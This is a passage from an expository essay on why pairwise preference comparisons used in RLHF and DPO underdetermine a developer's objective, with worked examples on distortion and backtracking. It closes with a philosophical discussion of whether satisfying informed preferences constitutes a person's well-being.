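More detailed questions about each prompt would not reveal $w$, because the data would still not show how the developer weighs a better answer to one prompt against a better answer to another. Changing $w$ only changes the unit in which the medicine answers are measured, so the developer's preferences stay the same, even among lotteries over those answers. The two developers in the proof also agree about such lotteries.

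Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models compared on three prompts. On one prompt, the first model removes a hazardous error from a medical recommendation, an improvement worth 100. On the other two, the second model has better spelling and style, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two prompts out of three, although the first is better overall by 99.6. If the medical improvement were worth only 0.3, the second model would be better by 0.1, with the same record of wins. A developer who picks the model with more wins is therefore making a substantive judgment that all wins are equally valuable, and in the original example that judgment selects the worse model.

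A developer could weight prompts by how often users send them, and RLHF does this whenever its training prompts resemble real use. But those weights don't reflect how much is at stake in each answer. If users ask about stains fifty times as often as about the two medicines, the developer still has to decide whether one missed drug interaction is worse than fifty rambling answers.

### How training settles the conflict

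Training always produces some model, so it settles these conflicts one way or another. Whitfill and Slocum looked for signs of this in a DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 comparisons from a validation set, which is kept out of training to check progress. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

At the start, every pair has a loss of $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.69, because training has not yet shifted the model towards either answer. A loss above this means the model favours the losing answer more, relative to the winner, than it did before training. So on about a quarter of the prompts, training moved the model in the wrong direction by the annotators' standard.

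Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that training makes trade-offs between prompts with no information about how to make them, but there are other possible explanations. Annotators often disagree, so even a model that had perfectly learned the majority's preferences would rank many pairs differently from their labels. Some of the deterioration may also come from a failure to generalise to prompts outside the training data. To establish a trade-off, one would need to show that the model could not have improved on these prompts without getting worse on others.

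A theorem in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) helps explain where the implicit weights come from. The paper starts from the information that comparisons contain, the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means matching these probabilities as closely as possible, on average over the comparisons in the dataset. A sufficiently flexible model can match them all if they have the form that Bradley and Terry assumed. Otherwise it has to fit some pairs badly, and pairs that appear more often count for more in the average. A developer who collects twice as many comparisons about tablecloths as about medicines therefore gives tablecloths twice the weight, probably without meaning to.

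### Ranking answers and ranking models

All of this concerns rankings of answers to one prompt at a time. A ranking of whole models contains the missing exchange rates. If a developer's ordering of models meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, Whitfill and Slocum show, two rewards $r$ and $r'$ both represent it exactly when

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x),$$

with $a$ positive. The constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt, as it can in a reward model, and it is harmless because it raises the value of all models equally. The scale $a$ has to be the same for every prompt, so nobody can make the medicine prompt more important without changing the ordering.

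The table compares this with what narrower rankings determine.

| What the developer ranks | Rewards that fit the ranking equally well |
|---|---|
| Answers to each prompt | Any increasing transformation of $r$, chosen separately for each prompt |
| Lotteries over answers to each prompt | $a(x)\,r(x,y) + b(x)$, with a separate scale for each prompt |
| Whole models, including models that answer at random | $a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$, with one scale for all prompts |

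An ordering that includes lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains how. If you prefer P to Q by exactly as much as you prefer R to S, you are indifferent between an even chance of P or S and an even chance of Q or R. With uneven odds, the ordering can also express that one gap is ten or a hundred times the other.

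The same idea gives the exchange rate between the tablecloth and the medicines. Compare AE with a model that always gives B and answers the medicine prompt with D with probability $p$, and with E otherwise. If the developer is indifferent between them, then

$$r(A) + r(E) = r(B) + p\,r(D) + (1-p)\,r(E),$$

which simplifies to $r(A) - r(B) = p\,[r(D) - r(E)]$. Indifference at $p = 1/100$ would mean that the correct warning is worth a hundred times as much as the clearer cleaning advice. The comparison reveals this because it trades a loss on one prompt against a gain on another, which no comparison within a single prompt can do.

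Whitfill and Slocum borrow their mathematics from the economics of uncertainty, where an option gives different prizes in different states of the world. A prompt corresponds to a state, an answer to a prize, and a model to an option. Their version lets the value of a prize depend on the state, just as an umbrella is worth more in the rain.

Missing information about the reward does not always matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether it does. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result. Rankings of answers pass this test when the model can give the top answer to every prompt, and fail it for AE and BD.

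Skalse and colleagues studied systems that act over many steps. In this setting, even perfect comparisons of whole sequences of actions can fail to determine the best behavior once chance affects the outcome. For example, a robot might have a choice between walking safely and trying to run at the risk of falling. Knowing that running is better than walking, and walking better than falling, does not settle whether it should try to run, but a ranking of lotteries over sequences would.

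### Why nobody collects rankings of models

Two leading chatbots differ on almost every prompt, so comparing them overall means reading a large sample of answers from both and weighing very different improvements against one another. There are also far too many possible models to compare. With only twenty prompts and two possible answers to each, there are more than a million combinations, not counting models that choose their answers at random.

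A developer who has a scale for the answers to each prompt can link the scales with one exchange rate for each additional prompt, without comparing every combination. But a popular chatbot receives a huge variety of prompts, and few people could say confidently whether their $p$ for the medicine prompt is 1/100 or 1/1000.

Leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes also leave the objective undetermined. They combine votes on individual answers into a ranking of models, so any information missing from the votes is also missing from the ranking. Whitfill and Slocum propose to keep asking annotators about one pair of answers at a time, but also to ask how much they would pay for the better one.

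### Preferences that no reward can express

Even a complete ranking of models gives a reward function only if the ranking meets certain conditions. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied these conditions in connection with the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start with preferences among histories (a system's possible sequences of observations and actions) and among lotteries over histories. One policy (a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model) is better than another if, from some point on, it always leads to a better lottery. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history so far, since the reward for each step can be the resulting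 change in the history's utility.

Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler reward that depends only on the latest step. To get such a reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which is that adding the same first step to the start of two histories must multiply the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. They prove that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when a reward of this kind, with suitable discounting of later steps, represents it.

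*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identifies reasonable goals that can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. In one example, as Bowling and colleagues describe it, a system faces two situations and has two possible actions. It should take a different action in each situation, but either pairing is acceptable. A chatbot developer could similarly want a model to use either British or American spelling, but the same one in every answer. No sum of separate rewards for each answer can express this. Suppose there are two prompts, with a reward for each spelling on each prompt. The two consistent models together receive each of the four rewards exactly once, and so do the two inconsistent models. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the consistent models can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones.

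A limit on dangerous answers can also lead to preferences that violate the independence condition. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose rate of dangerous answers is at most 1 percent. Model P is very helpful but has a rate of 1.5 percent. Model Q is less helpful and has a rate of 0.5 percent. The developer prefers Q because P exceeds the limit. If each is mixed half and half with a third model that never gives a dangerous answer, the rates fall to 0.75 and 0.25 percent. Both mixtures are now acceptable, and the developer prefers the one with P because it is more helpful. The independence condition forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that constrained goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

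A developer might also be unable to say how many clearer answers would make up for one dangerous one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable values. For such a developer, there is no weight $w$ for further questioning to reveal.

A preference that no reward can express may still be a usable objective. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives an example in which a developer compares policies by one criterion and uses another only to break ties. If safety comes first and helpfulness second, no gain in helpfulness can compensate for any loss of safety. This violates continuity, so no reward represents the preference, but there is still a best policy.

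They prove that, in general, a best policy exists if the ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and if mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses their order. Completeness and transitivity alone are not enough when "best" means best from every point that an interaction can reach. The result shows that orderings can serve as objectives, but it covers only orderings of lotteries over whole interactions, which are about as hard to collect as rankings of models.

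Colaço Carr and colleagues also consider systems that cannot tell all situations apart. Such a system can follow a best policy if and only if each group of situations it confuses has an action that is best in all of them. Otherwise, the system has to compromise, and somebody has to decide which compromise is best.

### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study compromises of this kind in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a language model as a set of strategies for answering, such as answering directly or checking every step, and a rule that assigns prompts to strategies. The model learns its strategies in its initial training on large amounts of text, and later training changes only the rule. The rule sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and treats all prompts in a category alike. This is a simplification, but Zhao and colleagues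 cite growing evidence that later training mostly reinforces abilities the model already has.

They then compare training to an election. Each prompt is a voter, each strategy is a candidate, and the ranking of the strategies' answers to that prompt is the ballot. Even if all the annotators agree, the voters differ because different prompts call for different strategies.

The Borda count is one way to count ranked ballots. With $m$ candidates, a ballot gives $m-1$ points to the candidate it ranks first, $m-2$ to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. A candidate's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below it, so the Borda count adds up wins in pairwise comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that found standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule.

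The first example has three prompts that the model cannot tell apart, so it must use the same strategy for all three. With specific numbers, the utilities of strategies X, Y and Z are as follows:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Z is nearly the best strategy on every prompt, while X fails completely on the third. The Borda count still picks X, because Z always ranks second and the ballots do not record how close it is to first.

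A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If Z's utility is lowered to 0.1 on every prompt, all three rankings stay the same, but Z's total falls to 0.3 and X becomes the best strategy by a wide margin. A rule that picked Z in the first case would also pick Z in the second, and would lose much more utility there than the Borda count lost by picking X in the first.

### How large the loss can be

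With the utilities in the table, X achieves a total of 2 when 2.7 was available, so the best result is 1.35 times the actual one. Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 would mean a method always finds the best option.

The ratio has no upper limit unless we restrict the utilities. If the first two prompts hardly matter, X earns almost nothing, while Z still earns 0.9 on the third. This is the problem of exchange rates again. Zhao and colleagues show that a large loss remains even if the utilities of all strategies sum to 1 on every prompt, which rules out such differences in scale.

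For any starting model and any training method, there is some utility function for which the best achievable average utility is at least on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ times what the method achieves, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This holds even if the method has unlimited computing power and unlimited error-free comparisons, and can request new comparisons during training. The theorem requires that prompts greatly outnumber both the strategies and the internal categories.

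Suppose a model must use the same one of 100 strategies on every prompt, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first on every prompt in the first group, strategy 2 on every prompt in the second, and so on up to strategy 10. The remaining strategies follow in a fixed order. Given these rankings, the method chooses a strategy, possibly at random. At least one of the ten leading strategies must have a probability of 10 percent or less of being chosen. Suppose it is strategy 7.

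Now choose utilities that make this as costly as possible. On prompts in the seventh group, strategy 7 is worth practically 1 and the others practically 0. On all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. Always using strategy 7 gives an average of

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109.$$

The method achieves at most

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019,$$

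so the best strategy is nearly six times as good. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about fifty.

A real model can tell many prompts apart, so it might avoid the problem by using strategy 7 only for the seventh group. To prevent this, the proof assigns prompts to groups at random. With enough prompts, each of the model's internal categories then contains a similar number from every group, however the model learns to sort them.

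The proof sets the utilities after the method's choice is fixed, using those that make the loss largest. It therefore shows that a large loss is possible, but not how often one occurs in training. The prompts in each random group also share nothing except their best strategy, whereas real problems that call for careful checking tend to have something else in common, which a model can learn to recognise. The bound weakens as models make finer distinctions, and it doesn't apply to a model with as many internal categories as prompts.

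Distortion also measures how far a model is from the best feasible one, and a model can be far from the best but still much better than where it started. The theorem is therefore consistent with InstructGPT's large improvement on GPT-3 by its annotators' standard. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to comparisons in which annotators sometimes choose the worse answer, since how often they do so might indicate how strong their preferences are.

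Whitfill and Slocum tested a less extreme case, using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts so that annotators could judge each model as a whole. DPO trained on plain comparisons, which in effect counts wins, favoured a model that the annotator judged at least as good as the alternative in about 83 percent of 401 cases. This is unsurprising, because a model that wins two of the three prompts is worse overall only if the third matters more than the other two together.

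Real training uses many more than three prompts, which helps if a model is equally likely to win on important and trivial prompts, because the differences in importance then tend to average out. But if the model wins mostly on trivial prompts, adding more prompts of the same kind only makes the wrong choice more certain.

### A test with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons are systematically biased against careful reasoning. Their main example is backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution to check or correct it. Backtracking makes answers longer, which is a slight drawback on easy problems, but it can prevent a wrong answer on hard ones.

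A model that could predict its mistakes could backtrack only when it was about to make one. Models seem unable to be this selective. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's responses to ten reasoning problems, and found that the vast majority of it served no purpose.

Suppose a direct strategy scores 0.1 higher than backtracking on each of eight easy problems, and backtracking scores 1 higher on each of two hard ones. The direct strategy wins eight of the ten comparisons, but backtracking has the higher total score because it gains 2 on the hard problems and loses 0.8 on the easy ones. Training on the comparisons would discourage backtracking, even though it is the better strategy overall.

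Zhao and colleagues used 50 questions to test whether comparisons penalise backtracking (according to the appendix, 50 from each of two collections, the mathematics set MATH and the mixed benchmark LiveBench). Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten responses to each question, and from the correct ones the researchers picked one that backtracked and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro then acted as the annotator and chose between the two, given either instructions modelled on those of Ouyang and colleagues or a brief request to pick the better response.

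With the longer instructions, the judge preferred the direct answer in 78 percent of the MATH pairs but only 52 percent of the LiveBench pairs, where it chose backtracking 41 percent of the time. With the brief request, the direct answer's share rose to 94 percent on MATH and 70 percent on LiveBench. These pairs set the shortest direct answer against the longest one with backtracking, so the judge may have preferred the direct answer only because it was shorter. When Zhao and colleagues used the shortest backtracking answer instead, the judge with the longer instructions still preferred the direct one, by 72 to 28 percent on MATH and 56 to 44 percent on LiveBench.

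The number of pairs is probably small, because a question could supply one only if the model had produced a correct response of each kind. The percentages are consistent with as few as 18 pairs from MATH and 27 from LiveBench. A language model's preferences among answers may also differ from those of human annotators.

A more serious limitation is that both answers in every pair were correct. The test therefore excludes the problems where backtracking is most useful, because it turns a wrong answer into a right one and an annotator would presumably prefer it. The results support half of the argument, that backtracking loses many comparisons on problems where it wasn't needed. The test does not measure how many comparisons backtracking would win on harder problems, or what would happen to a model trained on the judge's choices.

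For mathematics and code, developers can avoid the difficulty by rewarding correct answers directly, and Zhao and colleagues credit such training with the greatest advances in reasoning. They are concerned with tasks such as research reports and travel plans, where no program can check the result. They mention telling annotators not to penalise backtracking as one remedy, but that works only if the developer already knows which habits to protect.

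## The case that satisfying preferences is not the same as benefiting people

Even a ranking that recorded exactly how much a person prefers each option to every other would describe only what that person wants, not whether getting it would be good for them. On the preference-satisfaction view, a person is by definition better off exactly to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. According to its main rivals, well-being consists in states of mind such as pleasure, or in having certain goods, such as health and friendship, whether or not the person wants them.

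A preference is "satisfied", as the word is used here, if what the person prefers happens, even if nobody feels anything. A novelist who wants people to read her books after her death gets what she wanted if they do, although she never finds out.

### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the view according to which preferences count. On the actual version, the well-being of a man choosing between two pension plans consists in satisfying the preferences he has when he fills in the form, even if he has read only the first page of the brochure. The informed version counts the preferences he can form with accurate information and considered judgment, for instance after reading about the fees. The ideal version counts the preferences he would have with complete information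 and unlimited powers of reasoning.

The informed and ideal versions both require a person to have information and consistent preferences, such as transitive ones. The ideal version requires full information and full consistency. The informed version allows some gaps and inconsistencies, and how much a person needs to know can vary with the choice.

The ideal version has its own problem, because someone with complete information might be very unlike the actual person. A woman who knew everything about music might prefer a demanding string quartet to the songs she now loves. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that satisfying the preferences of a perfectly rational self might leave the actual person indifferent, or even upset. The usual reply is to ask what the idealised woman would want for her actual self, which would presumably be the songs. Critics still doubt that the actual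 woman would recognise such a different person as an authority on her life. Fumagalli regards the ideal version as untenable and defends only the informed one.

### Choosing on false beliefs

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, imagines a woman with an arsenic-laced drink in front of her. If she doesn't know what arsenic is, she may well prefer to drink it. The view that well-being is the satisfaction of actual preferences seems to imply that the drink makes her better off, which is absurd.

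A defender of actual preferences can reply that the drinker also prefers living to dying, and that this preference outweighs her thirst, so the drink frustrates her preferences more than it satisfies them. The philosopher Chris Heathwood has argued along these lines. But this reply replaces her ranking of drinks with her ranking of what the drinks lead to, which is most of what the informed version does. Hausman and McPherson reject every version of the view, but they accept that requiring informed preferences resolves most of the difficulties of the version based on actual preferences.

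Some bad choices involve no false belief. Hersch also describes a smoker who knows she could quit, judges correctly that smoking is bad for her, and keeps smoking out of weakness of will. Her choice need not count under the informed version, because it goes against her considered judgment. But an economist who observes only what she buys will still record a preference for cigarettes.

### Commitment

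In Hersch's variation, the woman knowingly drinks the arsenic because this is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people contains it. She has the facts, reasons well and gets what she prefers, but it would be strange to say that she died for her own benefit.

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) bases a general criticism of economics on a distinction between three kinds of motive, which Peter and Schmid (2005) summarise in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. People act from self-interest when they pursue their own welfare, in the narrow sense of welfare that depends only on the goods they enjoy themselves. They act from sympathy when other people's situation affects how well off they are. They act from commitment when their reason has nothing to do with their own welfare. If a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a starving stranger, she acts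 from sympathy if seeing him eat cheers her up, and from commitment if she stays hungry and merely thinks it was the right thing to do.

This objection weakens all three versions of the preference-satisfaction view, because neither more information nor better reasoning would make the woman keep the sandwich.

Sen also complained that economists use one preference ordering for too many purposes: to describe what a person chooses, to represent the person's interests and welfare, and to summarise what the person thinks ought to be done. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

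Daniel Hausman replied that "preference" should mean a ranking that takes everything into account, including commitments. By this definition, the woman who gives away her sandwich prefers to give it away, so the ordinary theory of choice can describe what she does. But the more a ranking reflects things other than the person's own good, the less it shows about that good.

Fanciullo takes up Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. In one sense she prefers wine but keeps her promise anyway, and in another she prefers water, given the promise. Fanciullo traces the two senses to two kinds of desire. People genuinely desire what attracts or excites them, but in a purely behavioural sense they also desire whatever they are disposed to do, such as going to the dentist. He argues that choices reveal behavioural preferences, while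 well-being depends on genuine ones. If he is right, an economist who sees Jill order water learns little about whether water was better for her.

Equating well-being with satisfying preferences in the narrower sense, which excludes promises and duties, also has the awkward consequence that keeping an unwelcome promise could never in itself be good for anybody.

Another possible repair is to count only preferences about one's own life. That deals with a case of Derek Parfit's, in which someone meets a sick stranger, hopes he will recover, and then forgets him. The stranger recovers years later, and it is hard to believe that this improves the life of the person who hoped for it. But parents want their children to flourish, and many would say that a child's happiness is part of their own good. Deciding which preferences are about a person's own life requires some view about what well-being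 includes.

### Adapted and manipulated preferences

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. If welfare is the satisfaction of actual preferences, he loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. Elster disagrees in *Sour Grapes* and argues that the fox would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes. He also objects that if preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so a government that aims to satisfy preferences has no guidance about what to do. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the adaptation Elster had in mind happens without the person noticing, as a way to escape the pain of wanting something out of reach.

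The fox has a false belief about the grapes, which accurate information would correct, so the informed version can handle his case. Amartya Sen considers harder, human cases, in which a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife all judge that their lives are going well. The labourer may know what owning land would bring and have stopped wanting it because the wanting was painful. If so, accurate information need not bring the preference back, and the objection applies to the informed version as well as the actual one. The ideal version avoids the objection only if perfect reasoning would undo the adaptation, which its definition does not guarantee.

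Martha Nussbaum describes women who had put up with bad conditions but began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker after a consciousness-raising programme. A defender of informed preferences can say that these women had always preferred clean water and only needed to learn that they could get it. This is plausible for many deprived people, since putting up with something is different from preferring it, but less plausible for someone who understands the alternatives and sincerely rejects them.

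Not every adaptation is a loss. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to what is possible, and few people would say she should keep longing to run. Asking whether each person endorses the new preference on reflection might distinguish her from the labourer, but the housewife may endorse hers too. Nussbaum's solution openly relies on a view about what matters. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some objects of desire are more central to the quality of a life than others, and that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

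Other people can also shape preferences deliberately. Suppose a company runs advertisements until teenagers feel ashamed of ordinary skin, then sells them a cream that works as described on the label. The buyers want the cream and know what they are getting. Both the actual-preference and informed-preference versions of the view seem to count each sale as a benefit, even though the buyers would have been at least as well off if they had never been made to want the cream.

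A defender of preference satisfaction could count only preferences that were formed in an acceptable way. But parents and teachers shape preferences too, usually without anyone objecting. Perhaps the best explanation of the difference is that a teacher offers reasons the pupil can examine, while the advertisements work by making people anxious. That explanation relies on a judgment about how people should influence one another, which doesn't follow from any fact about what the buyers prefer.

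### Preferences that depend on the frame

Suppose a patient chooses surgery over radiotherapy when her doctor tells her that 90 out of 100 patients survive the operation, but chooses radiotherapy when he tells her instead that 10 out of 100 die. Economists call the way a choice is presented its frame.

On the actual version, both preferences count, one for each frame, so there is no single answer about which treatment is better for her. The informed version is little better, because both statements are true and contain the same information. If she hears both, she may settle on one treatment, but her choice could depend on which statement she hears first. Even if a perfect reasoner would ignore the wording, as a defender of the ideal version can say, it doesn't follow that a perfect reasoner with this patient's values would choose surgery, or that her values are definite enough to determine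 a choice.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Economists often treat preference satisfaction as well-being despite these objections. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome partly blames the word "utility", which in plain English means usefulness. Broome (1991) recounts in *Utility* that Jeremy Bentham narrowed this meaning to an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Economists later used the word in two ways.

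In theories of consumers, markets and games, utility merely represents a person's preferences. But when economists evaluate policies, they often write the value of a situation as

$$W(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n),$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$. Here utility has to mean how well off each person is, since otherwise there would be no reason to want $W$ to be high.

An economist who uses one symbol for both preference and welfare can move from "she prefers X", through "X has higher utility for her", to "X is better for her" without noticing that the last step needs an argument. The conclusion is a claim about welfare, but it looks like a neutral report of her preference because "utility" is used for both. The word "welfare" can cause the same confusion. Fumagalli notes that some economists say they use it only as a technical term for preference rankings. In that sense, saying that a policy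 raises welfare doesn't imply that it benefits anyone.

Broome considers a worse mistake to be treating von Neumann and Morgenstern's cardinal utility as a measure of how much good something does a person. To see why, suppose that the goodness of a woman's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. She can have one hour for certain or a gamble with an even chance of two hours or none. The average is one hour either way, but she may dislike the risk and prefer the certain hour. A utility function that fits this preference is $u = \sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the number of hours. The certain hour has utility 1 and the gamble has expected utility

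$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} \approx 0.71.$$

The second hour adds only 0.41 to her utility, compared with 1 for the first, although by assumption both hours benefit her equally. Her utilities reflect both how good the outcomes are and how she feels about risk.

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and say that people maximise the expected value of the square root of their utility. The same choices would follow, so he concluded that the theorem "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in 1975 that the function expresses how much importance a person attaches to each goal because, "as its name shows, it is a utility function". Broome objects that Harsanyi drew an ethical conclusion from a piece of jargon.

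Broome acknowledges that there are better arguments for Harsanyi's position. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that "well-being" does not have a precise quantitative meaning of its own. If so, there may be no independent fact about how much good the second hour does against which to check a utility measure. This weakens Broome's objection to measuring amounts of good by utility. It does not support the inference that the arsenic was good for the woman who drank it, which concerns whether an outcome was better for her at all.

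### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson defend welfare economics, particularly cost-benefit analysis, without claiming that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being. In cost-benefit analysis, economists take what people would pay for something as a sign of how much they prefer it. On Hausman and McPherson's evidential view, preferences are fallible evidence of what is good for people. This evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

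Hersch sets out three conditions from Hausman's later work. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent to evaluate what is good for them, and choose with the aim of promoting their own well-being. The first condition excludes the woman who doesn't know what arsenic is, the second arguably excludes the contented labourer, and the third excludes the woman who gives away her sandwich. The evidential view already implies that the preference in each case is poor evidence, so none of these cases refutes it. But this also means that the person's well-being gives little reason to satisfy the preference.

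A thermometer reading can be good evidence of temperature without being the temperature itself. But checking whether a thermometer is reliable requires some other way of telling how hot things are. Hausman proposes that platitudes can provide this kind of check for well-being. Nearly everyone agrees that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, whether or not they share a theory of why.

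Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts that preferences might be evidence of what benefits people, but finds Hausman and McPherson's defence of using them this way incomplete. In Sarch's view, they still have to show either that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to use or that nothing better is available.

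Hersch presses the second of these points. Platitudes settle only the obvious cases, and policy-makers need help with the others, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether everyone should have to buy health insurance. They could assume that people who judge well in obvious cases also judge well in similar, less obvious ones. Hersch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that the same reasoning supports other measures of well-being equally well. For example, it is also a platitude that people usually know how well their own lives are going, which would justify asking them. They sometimes get this wrong too. In one experiment he cites, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole.

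Pain reported in the moment and pain judged afterwards can rank the same experiences differently. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients to report their pain during a colonoscopy and to evaluate the whole procedure later. The later evaluations had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03), but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain at any moment and the mean pain over the last three minutes. If a procedure's pain peaks at 8 and is still 7 at the end, that average is 7.5. Adding several minutes at level 2 lowers it to 5. The longer procedure contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more, but patients are likely to remember it as less bad and to prefer it next time.

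If well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain from moment to moment, the shorter procedure is better for the patient. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the longer one may be better. Agreeing that pain is bad does not settle which theory is right, because the disagreement is over how to count the pain. Hersch concludes that policy-makers in such cases must adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or stop trying to promote well-being.

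That conclusion is too bleak for the many decisions where different measures support the same choice, and Hersch accepts that they usually do. But where they conflict, pooling the evidence means deciding how much weight to give each measure, and Hausman and McPherson offer no way to do that without a theory. Fumagalli adds that the evidential view applies less widely than it seems to, since Hausman himself admits that its conditions, taken together, "are often not met".

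### The inner chooser

The economist Robert Sugden, who co-wrote *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argues against the idea that people have informed preferences at all. He says that economists who try to correct people's mistakes imagine a consistent chooser inside each person, whose preferences would emerge without bias and misinformation. Fumagalli quotes him as saying that this picture "lacks psychological foundations".

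The patient who switches between surgery and radiotherapy either already has an informed preference or would have one only in other circumstances. If she already has one, a settled ranking must underlie her two answers. But she may never have compared the treatments until the doctor asked, and then used whatever the doctor's wording brought to mind. If the preference is only hypothetical, it is unclear why it should have any bearing on what is good for her now. Both difficulties count against the informed version, and the second also counts against the ideal version, whose preferences are always hypothetical.

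Fumagalli replies that the informed version doesn't need an inner chooser, because a preference counts as informed if it meets certain conditions, whatever mental process produced it. He uses the method that Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel, which keeps only the conclusions that all of a person's choices support. If the patient never picks a third treatment when she could have surgery, however the doctor describes them, then by this method surgery is better for her. The method doesn't rank surgery against radiotherapy unless one of her choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about the treatments. Bernheim thinks that people often form an overall judgment only when they have to choose, so his method can hardly depend on their having formed one beforehand.

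Sugden also calls the hope of reconstructing informed preferences "a mirage", even if people have such preferences. Fumagalli answers that economists have more evidence than a few conflicting choices. They can ask factual questions to check whether people understood the options, track eye movements to see whether people looked at all of them, and find out which choices people would repeat. When someone's choices are partly cyclical, economists can work from the choices that form a consistent order. Experiments also suggest that people who notice a cycle in their own choices are willing to revise them.

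These replies rebut the charge that the informed version depends on a hidden agent, but they leave gaps. Bernheim concedes that his method "may not be very discerning" when inconsistencies are pervasive. Such gaps are tolerable in a method for evaluating policies but harder to accept in a theory of what well-being is. Most people would say surgery is better for the patient if it would give her ten more healthy years, even if her preference between the treatments changes with the wording.

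The philosopher Richard Kraut and others raise a more basic objection, that a thing is not good for someone simply because that person prefers it, however well informed the person is. Fumagalli responds that defenders of the informed version don't have to list everything that makes a life good, and that every theory of well-being faces doubtful cases. He adds that in many ordinary cases, people's informed preferences do concern their own lives, and people know whether they got what they wanted.

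Ordinary cases cannot settle this dispute, because Hausman and McPherson would also expect informed people to prefer mostly what is good for them. They think such preferences are good evidence of what benefits a person. To show that satisfying informed preferences constitutes well-being, one would have to look at cases where satisfying them seems not to benefit the person, such as the woman who knowingly drinks arsenic to save others. Fumagalli treats these cases as contested.

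He also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying misinformed or inconsistent ones. The argument has some force when the payoffs are a person's own goals, since misinformation often stops people from achieving them. But it does not answer the case of the contented labourer, whose goals have themselves adapted.

### What counts as informed

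The informed version would be especially attractive if someone with no opinion about the good life could apply it. The consistency conditions come closest to allowing this, since anyone can check whether a set of preferences is transitive without asking what they are for. But consistency doesn't determine how to repair a set that fails. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal puts a different option at the top.

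Information raises harder questions, because the facts about any option are endless. The smoker could study mortality statistics, look at photographs of diseased lungs, or read memoirs by people who loved smoking and regretted nothing. All of these sources may be accurate, and each may change her preferences in a different way. One could count only the facts that bear on her own concerns as relevant, as fees bear on the pension saver's concern for money. This works well for ordinary mistakes, but not for someone who has stopped caring about things that other people think would make her life better, because she has no reason to ask about them.

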